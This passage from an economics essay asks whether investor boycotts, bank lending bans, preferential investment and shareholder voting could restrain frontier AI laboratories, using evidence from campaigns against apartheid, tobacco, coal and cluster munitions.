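For AI-linked shares the calculation is 2.5 × 0.35 × 0.09 × 0.36 × 1/9, or 0.00315. The laboratory has the same figure as the small sector because it is a fifth of the size but has about five times as much risk of its own. The laboratory's figure is probably too high, because willing investors could offset its risk by selling other AI shares, which resemble it more closely than the market as a whole does. If those shares had a correlation of 0.9 with the laboratory, the rise would be only about 0.01 points.

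Investors might expect 9 per cent a year from the small sector, 11 per cent from AI-linked shares and 20 per cent from a young laboratory. The boycott would raise these to 9.04, 11.3 and 20.04 per cent. A change from 11 to 11.3 would hardly matter to a company that expects a new data centre to earn 15 per cent. Meta's cost of borrowing rose by three times as much during 2026, and Meta still increased its spending plans.

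The effect on the share price is larger, because investors apply the higher required return to every future year. A standard formula values a share at next year's cash divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. If investors want 11 per cent and expect profits to grow by 7 per cent a year, the gap is 4 points. Widening it to 4.3 points lowers the price by about 7 per cent, so a company planning to raise $80 billion by selling shares would get more than $5 billion less. For the single laboratory, starting from the same 4-point gap, the price would fall by about 1 per cent.

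### Is the effect too small to matter?

Berk and van Binsbergen use almost the same formula. They assume that the target is as volatile as the whole market, so they replace γσ² with the 6-point premium on shares. Their "dirty" companies are the large American ones outside FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet social and environmental criteria. These made up 27 per cent of the market by value and had a correlation of 0.93 with the "clean" ones. Funds with social or environmental aims held about 2 per cent of mutual fund money, so divestment raises the dirty companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. Even the highest industry estimate of the share invested this way, about a third of the total, gives only 0.11 points.

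They also found that share prices rose by 0.24 per cent when companies joined the index between 2002 and 2021, a rise they could not distinguish from zero. This test only weakly supports the theory. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, notes that, by their own account, such a test has close to a 50 per cent chance of getting the direction of the effect wrong. The case that divestment does almost nothing therefore depends mainly on the model.

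AI-linked shares are a third of the market, and the dirty companies were already more than a quarter of it, so size alone is not a reason to dismiss the result for AI. AI differs mainly in the other inputs, since its shares are more volatile and, in the example above, less like the rest of the market. If investors with 2 per cent of wealth refused to hold AI shares, the return required on them would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. That is 13 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure, but still too small a rise to stop a company building a data centre.

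The result changes more for a very large boycott. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that socially responsible investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. For AI-linked shares, the required return would rise by one percentage point if investors holding 26 per cent of wealth refused to own them. If the correlation were 0.93 instead of 0.8, that threshold would be about 48 per cent.

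*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) suggests that the model leaves out an effect on managers' beliefs. It studied the cost of capital that companies think they face, which managers use to choose projects. Green and brown (heavily polluting) companies reported similar figures until 2016, when sustainable investing began to grow quickly. Since then, green companies' figures have been about 1 percentage point lower on average, a gap more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Some of the largest energy companies also began to use a lower figure for their greener divisions. Sustainable investing may not explain the whole gap, because climate policy could have made green projects look safer over the same years. But if managers believe that investors will penalise their companies for polluting, they may change their plans even when the market price hardly moves.

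Chang and Hong (2026) argue in *Impact Trickles Down* that studies of individual companies miss part of the effect. In their theory, when harm grows with production, the most productive companies outbid others for investors and other partners who care only about profit, so that they can avoid cleaning up. Those with other motives leave, apparently without changing those companies. But their departure also affects who deals with less productive companies, which may behave better as a result. If the leading laboratory attracted all the investors who care only about profit, the benefit would appear at its weaker rivals, which would do little to reassure someone who thinks the leader is the main danger.

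### Why a large target is harder to boycott

An investor gives up very little diversification by avoiding a small sector, but much more by avoiding a third of the market. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the target's size. For a $10 billion fund, the risk-adjusted loss is equivalent to losing about $1.2 million a year if it refuses the small sector in the table, and $61 million a year if it refuses all AI-linked shares.

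The loss also grows as the boycott spreads, because the return on the refused shares rises. Once investors holding 26 per cent of wealth had joined, each $10 billion fund would give up the equivalent of $91 million a year, and its trustees would face more pressure to leave the boycott. A boycott of a large target therefore needs a smaller share of wealth to join, but each investor has a stronger reason not to. A fund could avoid most of the loss by refusing only one laboratory's shares, but the effect would also be far smaller.

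Retained profits weaken the effect further, since a hyperscaler that spends its own cash doesn't have to sell shares at the lower price. In theory, it should still compare the return on a new data centre with the return on buying back its own shares, which is higher because the boycott has lowered their price. Managers determined to win a race in AI may not make that comparison. If they do buy back shares, the company has less cash for data centres, but it also helps replace the boycotters as a buyer and pushes the share price back up.

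### Could expensive money make a laboratory more dangerous?

The argument so far depends on a company doing less harm when it has less money. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) found that polluting companies do more harm for each dollar of sales when capital becomes expensive, while clean companies barely change. One example compares Travelers, an insurer, with Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other building materials. Travelers emits so little carbon that cheaper capital could hardly reduce its emissions. If Martin Marietta undid the efficiency gains it had made since 2016, its emissions would rise by about a million tonnes a year, 30 times Travelers' total emissions.

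Hartzmark and Shue explain this by the timing of costs and profits. Suppose a company's cost of capital is 10 per cent and it can choose between two projects. The dirty one pays $10 million next year and every year after, so it is worth 10/0.10, or $100 million. The clean one needs new equipment and pays only $5 million next year, but its income grows by 5 per cent a year. It is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.05), also $100 million. If the cost of capital rises to 12 per cent, the dirty project is worth $83 million and the clean one $71 million, so the company now prefers the dirty one.

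Hartzmark and Shue's data cover American companies from 2002 to 2020. Powell reports from the revised paper that when capital becomes 1 percentage point more expensive for a brown company, it tends to emit an extra 6.2 tonnes for every $1 million it earns in sales. The researchers used shocks such as a bad year for the whole industry, rather than isolating changes caused by sustainable investors, and assumed that companies would react to a boycott in the same way.

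The increase is small. The brown company in their calculations already emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, so another 6.2 tonnes adds about half a per cent. They also estimate the overall effect of a boycott of the whole brown industry that opens a gap of 1 percentage point in the cost of capital between an imaginary brown company and a green one, each with $35 billion of sales. Total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes, because the brown company becomes dirtier and its sales hardly fall. That rise is less than 0.2 per cent of the brown company's emissions.

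Hartzmark and Shue also accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital shrinks a company until its total emissions fall. Whether the policy backfires therefore depends on what the investor wants. An investor who wants the same amount of cement with less carbon should worry about dirtier production, but one who wants less cement should not worry much. People who fear AI are similarly divided. Some want laboratories to build powerful systems more carefully, while others think nobody should build them yet and could welcome a poorer industry even if each laboratory became more careless.

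The cement result is a poor guide to whether a laboratory short of money would cut safety first, because the harmful choice in cement pays quickly, while building a more dangerous AI system may be slow and expensive. Safety testing does resemble the clean project in that it costs money and delays sales now, while much of the benefit comes later or goes to people outside the laboratory. But training a larger model is also a long-term investment. The laboratory spends billions on compute before the model earns anything, so a higher cost of capital should discourage the next training run as well as the testing.

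The effect would depend largely on when the money ran short. If a laboratory expected the higher cost, it could sign fewer compute contracts and train smaller models. If it lost funding after signing them, it would still owe the payments, as Anthropic would on most of its cloud contracts. It could then cut only spending it had not committed to, such as staff and outside testing, and it would want to release new models sooner to bring in revenue. Cutting the safety team might save little compared with the bill for compute, but releasing a model three months sooner could be worth a great deal. A sudden boycott of a heavily committed laboratory is therefore more likely to make it reckless than a gradual one announced years ahead. This is an inference from how laboratories pay for compute, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

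### Rewarding the safest laboratory

A fund that will never buy AI shares gives a laboratory no reason to improve. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2023), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, compare this with paying a manager a flat salary, which costs little but stays the same whatever she does. They propose "tilting", in which the investor generally avoids a harmful industry but holds a company that has taken steps to reduce its harm.

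In one model, a company's manager can take a corrective action that reduces both the harm the company does and its value. The company also raises money to expand, which increases both. A large investor announces in advance either that she will never hold the shares or that she will buy them if the manager takes that action. Her purchase raises the share price, which rewards the manager but also helps a harmful company grow.

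Suppose the company does 100 units of harm. If exclusion makes it 2 per cent smaller, 98 units remain. If tilting leads to a reform that cuts the harm by 10 per cent, and the investor's purchase keeps the company at full size, 90 remain. But if the reform cuts the harm by only 1 per cent, 99 remain, and exclusion is more effective. Edmans and colleagues conclude that tilting works best when reform is effective and costs the company little, and the manager cares about the share price. They think it may suit fossil fuels, because oil companies can develop clean energy, while exclusion may suit controversial weapons, whose makers can do little to reduce the harm. The same reasoning applies to venture capital and bank loans.

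People worried about AI disagree about whether reforming a laboratory would make its work much safer. If outside testing, better security and slower releases would greatly reduce the danger, investors should reward the laboratory that adopts them. But if any laboratory that builds a superhuman system is likely to lose control of it, there is no useful reform to reward.

Tilting and exclusion both work through the share price, but a price change too small to stop a company from expanding can still be large enough to pay for a reform. In the example of the single laboratory, a boycott by investors holding a tenth of all wealth lowered the price by about 1 per cent. If the laboratory were worth $1 trillion, those investors could offer its shareholders a gain of roughly $10 billion by agreeing to buy after a reform, so a reform that cost $3 billion would be worth making. If the investors held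 2 per cent of wealth, the gain would be about $2 billion, and less if other AI shares are close substitutes. These sums assume that all the investors apply the same test and keep holding the shares for as long as the reform lasts.

Tilting also has an advantage when other buyers step in. Edmans and colleagues add to their model a trader who cares only about profit and buys half of whatever shares the responsible investor leaves. This trader weakens both strategies, but weakens exclusion more because exclusion leaves more shares to buy.

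When an investor cares only about reducing harm, her promise to buy a laboratory's shares after it reforms is hard to believe. Once it has reformed, she has no reason to buy, since buying would help it grow. The manager can foresee this and won't reform. An investor who also wants profit is more believable because profit gives her a reason to buy. In a newer version of the model, where the investor cannot commit in advance, Edmans and colleagues find that reform happens only if she cares about harm to a moderate degree. By that logic, a pension fund could make a more credible offer than a charity devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe.

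The investor must also be able to tell whether the reform is real. When public evidence is poor, she has to offer a bigger reward for reform. She may ignore good private information, because her clients could accuse her of greenwashing (presenting something harmful as green) if she bought a company with a low rating. An AI fund would have the same problem if it knew a laboratory had improved its security but could not publish the details.

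Choosing within an industry has another advantage. In an example Powell reports from Hartzmark and Shue, emissions fell by 18,326 tonnes when investors favoured the cleaner company within an industry instead of avoiding the industry. Customers can switch cement makers much more easily than they can replace cement with software. Many businesses can also switch between laboratories' models, so a laboratory with cheaper capital could take sales from its rivals. This would reduce danger only if the favoured laboratory was really safer and didn't use the money to speed up the race.

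### Should people who fear AI own AI shares?

Some people who think AI could cause human extinction own shares in the companies building it, usually through an index fund. Others with the same fear think they should sell.

People who keep their shares argue that one saver cannot move the price. If she sells, someone who cares only about profit will buy, and a company that gets less money from one investor will raise more from others. If she keeps her shares, she can use the returns to pay for safety research or to take time off work to do it. AI shares would also pay best if AI advanced quickly, which is when she might most want money for safety work.

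Their critics reply that a tiny contribution to an enormous harm can still be a serious wrong, and that many small savers together hold a lot of shares. They also doubt that other investors will replace the money withheld. In a boom, investors often follow one another, so one person's decision to invest or not may lead others to do the same.

Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an index fund, including $35,000 in AI-linked shares, and moves that $35,000 into other shares. The price of AI shares falls by far too little to notice, but the fall applies to trillions of dollars' worth of them. As a rough estimate, using the model above with the same assumptions, the AI companies lose about $25,000 of market value in total. So the critics are right that a small sale has some effect, and that the effect is not small compared with the sum sold.

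But the companies lose cash only when they issue new shares. If they sell new shares worth 1 per cent of their total value each year, her decision costs them about $250 a year. Her own loss, after allowing for risk, is equivalent to about $500 a year. If the companies issued twice as many shares, they would also lose about $500 a year.

On these figures, she would do more good by keeping the shares and giving the $500 to safety work, if a dollar of safety work helps at least half as much as a dollar of AI investment hurts. Most people who fear AI would accept that assumption, since they think safety work is badly short of money. The strongest argument for owning AI shares is therefore that the gains can pay for something better. The argument fails if she spends the gains on herself, as many savers would.

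The strongest argument for selling concerns the investor's judgement rather than the share price. Someone with a third of her savings in AI companies has a financial reason to believe that they are careful and to oppose a law that would slow them down. This matters most for people whose judgement others rely on, such as safety researchers and officials. Publicly refusing to hold the shares can also add to the stigma on the industry, which a quiet donation cannot do.

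An investor invited to join a laboratory's private funding round has an even stronger case for refusing, because the laboratory would receive her money. But another investor may take her place, as would probably have happened in Anthropic's oversubscribed 2025 round.

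## What did earlier divestment campaigns and lending bans achieve?

Campaigns that persuaded investors to sell shares have rarely done measurable financial damage to the companies they targeted. Banks that stopped lending to coal companies appear to have achieved more, including the early closure of some power plants. The difference fits the theory, since a company loses no cash when a shareholder sells but may need a loan by a fixed date.

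### South Africa: companies with little to lose

In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners urged American institutions to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether the pressure hurt share prices. They used event studies, which measure how prices move around announcements. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 3 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, researchers attribute the other 2 points to the announcement. They examined announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and companies' withdrawals from South Africa, and found little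 discernible effect on the companies, banks or South African markets.

Their explanation is that the companies did very little business there. A company that earns 1 per cent of its profit in a country loses only about 1 per cent of its value if it leaves, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary daily movements. The result is therefore a poor guide to campaigns against a company's main business, such as frontier AI at OpenAI and Anthropic.

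They also suggest, in a passage that NextBillion quotes, that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". This applies more directly to AI, because AI laboratories have plenty of indifferent investors to turn to, as Anthropic's oversubscribed 2025 funding round showed.

Welch has also argued that even government sanctions had little effect. In a lecture reported by the Daily Bruin (2014), he said the Johannesburg stock market showed no statistically significant change when the US Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 restricted trade and bank lending. But a share index is a narrow measure of an economy, and South Africa's limits on how much money residents could move abroad may have supported local share prices. A student campaigner at the lecture replied that divestment was a political tool, not an economic one.

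### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares

In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk looked for the effects of investors quietly avoiding alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies for decades. They compared American companies in these industries with otherwise similar companies, using share returns from 1965 to 2006. Pension funds and other institutions that face public scrutiny owned less of the "sin" companies, and fewer analysts followed them. As theory predicts, the sin companies' shares returned more than those of the comparison group, by roughly 3 percentage points a year.

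The gap seems too large for a small boycott to explain. In the previous section's example, when investors with a tenth of all wealth boycotted a small sector, the required return rose by only 0.04 points. Either far more investors avoided sin shares or something else raised the shares' returns. Tobacco companies faced enormous lawsuits, and investors may have wanted extra return for that risk. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that the premium disappears once researchers allow for these companies' high profits and cautious spending, since companies with those traits have done well in other industries too.

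Johnsen (2017) summarises contrary evidence from research on boycotts across industries. A premium remained after the researchers accounted for lawsuits, neglect by investors and shares that are hard to trade. It also varied with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors, as expected if their refusal to invest caused the premium.

Even if the premium was real, it may not have restrained the companies. Cigarette makers earned more cash than they needed and seldom had to sell new shares, so a low share price mostly benefited investors willing to buy them. Sin companies also relied more on debt than their peers, and could borrow from lenders the public rarely noticed.

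A fast-growing AI laboratory is more vulnerable to a low share price because it sells new shares to pay for compute. Its share price also depends more on profits far in the future. For the growing company in the previous section, whose investors wanted an 11 per cent return and expected 7 per cent growth, a rise of 3 percentage points in the required return would cut the share price by more than 40 per cent. But a laboratory's fast growth also attracts buyers, whereas investors could ignore a brewery.

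### Why refusing a loan can hurt more than selling shares

A hypothetical coal company owes six banks $100 million each, all due in March. It earns $80 million a year, so it can't repay the loans from profits and expects to renew them. A large shareholder selling its stake wouldn't change what the company has to repay in March, but if four of the banks refused to renew, it would have to find $400 million by then.

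The two remaining banks would have to triple their loans to replace the lost credit, but banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower. A new bank would need time to examine the company's mines, contracts and accounts, and would wonder why the old lenders had left. If no lender fills the gap, the company must sell assets, close plants or default. Shares, by contrast, have no repayment date, and a buyer on the stock exchange doesn't need to know the seller or negotiate with the company.

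In the summer of 1985, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Within weeks the government had suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase acted mainly because unrest had made the loans risky, so the episode is evidence that banks can put a country under financial pressure by withdrawing credit, but not that campaigners can persuade them to do it.

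Fossil fuel companies also get most of their new money from bank loans and bonds, according to *Divestment*, a report to the University of Cambridge (Quigley, Bugden and Odgers, 2020). *The Long Term Will Be Decided Now* (Cushing, 2025), a paper for the American environmental group the Sierra Club, argues that shareholder divestment is not enough and that investors' influence depends on the kind of capital they supply.

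### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The best evidence on lending comes from *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024). Green and Vallee collected 126 policy statements on coal from 82 banks and scored each policy from 0 to 1 by how many kinds of financing it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it refused to finance only new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. The British bank Barclays scored 0.93. It stopped financing new and expanded coal projects in 2019, and a year later began refusing companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal. That limit was due to fall to 30 per cent in 2025 and 10 per cent in 2030.

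Green and Vallee then measured how far each coal company depended on banks with strict policies:

$$\text{exposure}_{f,t} = \sum_b w_{f,b}\, s_{b,t}$$

Here w is the share of company f's borrowing that came through bank b between 2009 and 2013, and s is the strength of that bank's policy in year t. A company that had relied on Barclays for 80 per cent of its debt and MUFG for the rest would have an exposure of 0.77 once both policies applied in full. With the shares reversed, its exposure would be 0.30. Because the companies chose their banks before the policies existed, their exposure should not reflect their later troubles. Green and Vallee also compared companies of similar size in the same country to remove the effects of national laws and demand for coal.

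One study covers the loans and bonds of 486 coal companies from 2005 to 2021. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure to lending bans, a typical difference between companies, took on 20 per cent less new debt a year. Borrowing fell most at small companies, mining companies and those most dependent on coal. There was little sign that the companies found new banks or sold more shares instead.

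The 20 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on the unit used to measure borrowing. Many companies borrow nothing in some years, so Green and Vallee took the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed. With this method, a company that stops borrowing appears to have made a larger cut if the data are in dollars than if they are in millions of dollars. They also found that the chance that a company borrowed at all in a given year fell by 3.2 percentage points, from about 57 to 54 per cent, and that those that did borrow showed no significant drop in the amount. These measures suggest that lending fell by closer to 6 per cent than 20.

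The evidence on power plants doesn't depend on that calculation. After 2015, a plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year. If 2 in every 100 plants would otherwise have closed, nearly 3 would close at the higher exposure. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that the exposed companies just owned worse plants.

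Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented about a gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, without counting emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* puts the reduction at 0.62 gigatons. World coal production was still growing. The study's main weakness is that five banks account for 88 per cent of the weight in its estimate of lost borrowing. If those banks' clients were declining for unrelated reasons, much of the result would disappear, although Green and Vallee found no sign of this before the policies began.

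Other lending bans have done much less. In *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, Haushalter and colleagues found no meaningful change in average lending or mining after earlier promises by banks to stop financing companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. They suspect that banks announced the policies under pressure and to look green. Green and Vallee also describe research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop certain kinds of customer. Borrowers that lost their bank replaced the whole loan elsewhere, because few banks were involved.

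The banks with coal policies, by contrast, had supplied 60 per cent of the industry's debt. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, called its banking relationships strong. By 2023 he said coal producers found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside money. Yet many of the policies still have many exceptions. Jamet and Bousquet examined 111 banks in 31 countries and found that most coal exits were partial and that coal companies still received a lot of financing.

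Small cloud companies that borrow to buy AI chips are in much the same position as the coal companies that suffered most. Because their chips lose value within a few years, they must also expect to repay or renew loans sooner than the owner of a power plant that runs for decades. Hyperscalers are better protected because they borrow less than half of what they spend and their bonds appeal to thousands of investors.

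Banks could still refuse to arrange those bond sales, and many coal policies cover that work. But coal was a small part of most banks' business, so they gave up little by leaving it. The largest technology companies now borrow heavily, so a bank that turned them away would lose large fees. The policies would have to cover most large banks at once, and each bank could earn more by staying out and taking the business the others refused.

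### A compulsory ban: cluster munitions

A government could remove that temptation by making the refusal compulsory. The nearest precedents are laws against financing cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and later kill civilians. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its member countries to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or to assist anyone else in doing so. It doesn't mention investment, but some governments consider financing a form of assistance. The Cluster Munition Monitor, a campaign coalition's annual report, counts 11 countries with laws that explicitly ban it, though these laws define financing very differently.

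| Country and starting year | What the law forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2007 | Loans and guarantees to producers, and buying their shares or bonds on one's own account | Index funds, and money for a producer's unrelated projects |
| Ireland, 2008 | Investing public money in producers | Private investment |
| New Zealand, 2009 | Providing or investing money with the intention or knowledge that it will pay for the weapons | Shares in a producer when the money has no known link to the weapons |
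| Netherlands, 2013 | Loans to producers, and buying their shares or bonds | Indexes and outside funds in which producers make up less than 5 per cent, and unrelated projects |
| Switzerland, 2013 | Direct financing of the weapons, and indirect financing meant to get round that ban | Ordinary shareholdings |

The exceptions matter because money is interchangeable. If a bank lends a weapons maker $100 million for a helicopter factory, the company can spend $100 million of its own on bombs. When a law bans only money meant for the weapon, lenders can easily comply without reducing the producer's funds. The Belgian and Dutch laws cover the whole company, but exempt many index investors.

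Some producers did stop making cluster munitions. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop, and blamed weak orders and difficulty getting government approval for foreign sales. The US government had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia a few months earlier. The financing bans may have made the decision easier, but Textron also makes aircraft and could drop a minor product without much loss. In 2020 Hanwha, a South Korean company that many funds had excluded, moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company and sold it. This made Hanwha acceptable to more investors, but the separate company continued production.

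These laws largely did not affect producers in Russia, China and other countries outside the treaty, because governments pay for the weapons directly. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of the financing bans from that of the treaty, which also took away customers.

As with cluster munitions, only a few companies build frontier AI, so a regulator could easily name them. But a laboratory can't drop frontier AI as Textron dropped cluster munitions, because frontier AI is its main product. A hyperscaler could copy Hanwha by moving its frontier work into a separate company, then supply that company with compute under an ordinary commercial contract. To prevent this, a ban would have to cover suppliers' credit as well as loans and shares. Even then, it wouldn't cover profits from customers or foreign state funds.

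### Can a small pledge move a large industry?

The strongest evidence that divestment can affect share prices without a large sale comes from the fossil fuel campaign. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) used Twitter to identify the 25 days on which divestment pledges attracted the most attention. Over the three days around each, shares in the American companies that campaigners had targeted for their coal, oil and gas reserves fell by an average of 0.9 per cent more than expected from movements in the wider market. The companies' losses totalled $87 billion over the 25 events.

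Shares in other heavy emitters, such as cement makers and airlines, fell by 0.2 per cent, although the campaign had not asked anyone to sell them. Shares in companies with top climate ratings did not fall significantly. Becht and colleagues conclude that investors were reacting to the prospect of stricter climate laws, which would hurt every heavy emitter, rather than to the sales themselves.

In July 2018 Ireland's parliament ordered the state investment fund to sell its shares in companies that earned more than a fifth of their revenue from fossil fuels. The fund held only €72 million of such shares. Yet over seven days, 40 large American fossil fuel companies lost $21 billion more in market value than the overall market's movements would predict, even though the fund owned shares in only 16 of them.

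Part of that loss probably came from a fall in oil prices rather than from Ireland's vote. The calculation adjusts for world share prices but not for oil prices, and Brent crude fell by about 7 per cent on 11 July, the day before the vote, as Libya prepared to reopen its oil ports. In Becht's slides, *Shareholders and Divestment Decisions*, the window for such events starts one day before the announcement, so it would include that fall. But cheaper oil can't easily explain everything, because heavy emitters in general also fell, by 1.7 per cent, and airlines should have gained from cheaper fuel.

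Choosing the most viral days also makes it harder to isolate the effect of divestment, because people share divestment news more when the climate is already in the headlines, and the same headlines may move share prices. A window of a few days also can't show whether the losses lasted. Ordinary sales attract less attention and seem to have less effect. *Does Money Talk?* found that investors' sales after environmental and social incidents were fairly small and that the average market reaction was close to zero.

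Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, found that the threat of selling shares works mainly at companies whose chief executive's wealth depends heavily on the share price. That could give investors some influence over founders who own large stakes in AI companies. But if a divestment pledge lowers share prices only by making regulation seem more likely, it will have little effect on AI shares while investors expect governments not to regulate the industry.

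### What would show that stigma leads to regulation?

For stigma to work through regulation, a pledge must lower an industry's standing, the lower standing must make a law more likely, and the law must restrain the companies. Ormazabal (2025) reports that a 2020 review by Julian Kölbel and colleagues found no evidence on stigma, and credits Becht and colleagues with filling that gap. Share prices are only indirect evidence because they reflect what investors expect lawmakers to do.

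The order of events offers some support for the idea that divestment pledges influence climate policy. Becht and colleagues found that divestment pledges tended to come before net-zero promises in the same places. Trinity College Dublin promised to divest in 2016, parliament passed the divestment law in 2018, and by 2021 Ireland had a climate law that ended new licences for oil and gas exploration. But a country whose voters worry about the climate is likely to produce all three, and the university could have come first because universities can act faster than parliaments. Government policy can also influence lenders. Jamet and Bousquet found that banks' coal policies tend to follow the energy and environmental policies of their home countries.

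Researchers could get better evidence from close votes, by comparing cities where pension trustees narrowly approved divestment with cities where they narrowly rejected it. The two groups should have had similar politics before the vote. If the stigma theory is right, local legislators in the cities that approved divestment would later vote for tighter rules more often, newspapers there would describe the industry more harshly, and fewer graduates would apply to work in it. If the two groups stayed alike, the pledges probably reflected public opinion rather than changing it.

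A similar test might work for South Africa. Congress passed the 1986 sanctions over President Reagan's veto, and researchers could check whether members with universities in their districts that had divested were more likely to support the sanctions than colleagues with the same party and voting record. Teoh and colleagues' null result doesn't settle whether divestment increased support for sanctions, because companies with little business in South Africa had little to lose from a law.

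Some American states punish financial institutions that divest from fossil fuels. In *Divestment more than just selling shares*, Becht asks why anyone would legislate against something that has no effect. Politicians might do so to defend an important local industry against an insult, whether or not it loses money. The laws also show that stigma can lead governments to protect an industry as well as restrict it.

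AI campaigners would find it easier to tell a simple story because they would have only a few companies to name. But many people use and like those companies' products, which adds to the difficulty Kemp and colleagues saw in casting the companies as villains. Time is also an obstacle. The fossil fuel campaign began on American campuses in 2011, ten years before Ireland's climate law, and frontier AI could change beyond recognition in less time than that.

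### How long do commitments last?

A divestment pledge can send a message only while the institution keeps it, and Princeton University has partly reversed its own. In 2022 it cut financial ties with 90 companies involved in tar sands and thermal coal, which is burned in power plants, and promised to sell all its listed fossil fuel shares. It finished selling by February 2024. In 2026 it ended the ban on listed oil and gas companies but kept the one on coal and tar sands. These details come from the Daily Princetonian, as quoted at length in *Princeton, Facing A $11.3 Billion Shrinking of Its Endowment*, a post on a blog hostile to divestment.

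Vincent Tuohey, who runs the endowment, wrote that the university needed more flexibility while its finances were strained. A few months earlier it had cut its forecast of long-term returns from 10.2 to 8 per cent a year, which implied that it would have $500 million less to spend each year than expected. He also said it was "not obvious" that the old policy had helped the endowment towards net-zero emissions. The timing suggests that financial pressure played a part, but nobody has shown that excluding the shares caused the shortfall.

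Harvard's case is less clear. In 2021 it said it would let its remaining fossil fuel investments expire. In *Harvard Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment. Has It Kept Its Promise?*, Hernandez, Mancini and Santelli (2026), who lead the student group that campaigned for the promise, accuse Harvard of breaking it. Harvard's managers published no climate report in 2025, and the 2026 report omitted the share of the endowment still tied to fossil fuels.

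The students also point to a fund, mostly owned by Harvard, with an indirect stake in an oil producer, and to a $225.4 million account apparently run by an energy investor. That account is about 0.3 per cent of the $68 billion endowment, and no public record shows which companies it holds. The students concede that these investments do not technically break the promise, which allowed indirect holdings to wind down over time. Without the missing figure, outsiders can't tell whether the holdings are shrinking.

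Indirect investments make divestment promises expensive to keep as well as hard to check. Cambridge invested through dozens of outside managers and had only 2.8 per cent of its fund in fossil fuels in 2019. But its investment office estimated that full divestment would cost about £40 million a year, because the university would have to give up those managers and the above-market returns they had earned. The managers might not have kept beating the market, but a university that believes the estimate has a strong reason to limit its promise.

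An AI exclusion would probably be harder to sustain than either university's policy. AI-linked companies make up so much of the market that a fund that avoided them all during a boom could fall far behind its peers within a year, and its trustees would have to explain the gap to members. A ban on one or two laboratories might last longer. A law would be harder to abandon than a trustees' policy, but a government could still repeal a financing ban if it came to see frontier AI as vital to its defence. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025 for the same kind of reason, because it feared an attack by Russia.

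## Do investors gain more by staying and pressing for change?

In theory, shareholders who stay and vote can change a company more than those who sell, as long as most of them care a little about harm and the company does what they vote for. The second condition rarely holds in frontier AI. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, and the boards of other American companies can usually ignore a vote they dislike.

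### Why a vote can achieve more than a sale

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare two ways for investors to act on their conscience. Exit means selling or boycotting, and voice means voting and other forms of engagement.

Suppose outside safety testing would cost an AI company's owners $200 million and prevent $300 million of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $200. Her vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case her $200 buys a net gain of about $100 million for everyone else. Even if she values a dollar in a stranger's pocket at a tenth of a cent, the gain is worth $100,000 to her. As an approximation, she votes for the testing if

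$$\lambda\,(B - C) > s\,C$$

where B is the harm prevented, C the cost to the company, s her share of the company and λ the value she puts on a dollar for someone else.

If she sold her shares instead, someone else would buy them and the company would still not pay for the testing. In the model, selling therefore produces the best outcome for society only if all investors care a great deal about the effects on society, while voting does so if a majority care even slightly. If most investors care only about profit, selling is more effective than voting, although neither generally produces the best outcome.

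The model assumes that the company follows the majority vote, but most shareholder proposals in the US are only advisory. It also assumes that investors spread their money widely, so that each bears little of the cost. An owner with 2 per cent of the company would lose $4 million in this example, and would vote for the testing only if she valued a stranger's dollar at more than 4 cents. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake of roughly that size. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so they would personally lose less.

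Competition between laboratories can also reduce the benefit of testing. If testing delayed one laboratory's products and customers moved to a more careless rival, it might prevent only $150 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Even a shareholder who cared about strangers would then vote against it. Investors who own shares in all the laboratories could avoid this problem by voting for the same testing rule at each one.

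### Can the threat to sell strengthen engagement?

Becht calls the choice between selling and engaging a false dichotomy. A fund can press a company for several years, then publicly sell its shares if the company refuses to change. Since a well-publicised sale signals disapproval, managers have a reason to make concessions before it happens.

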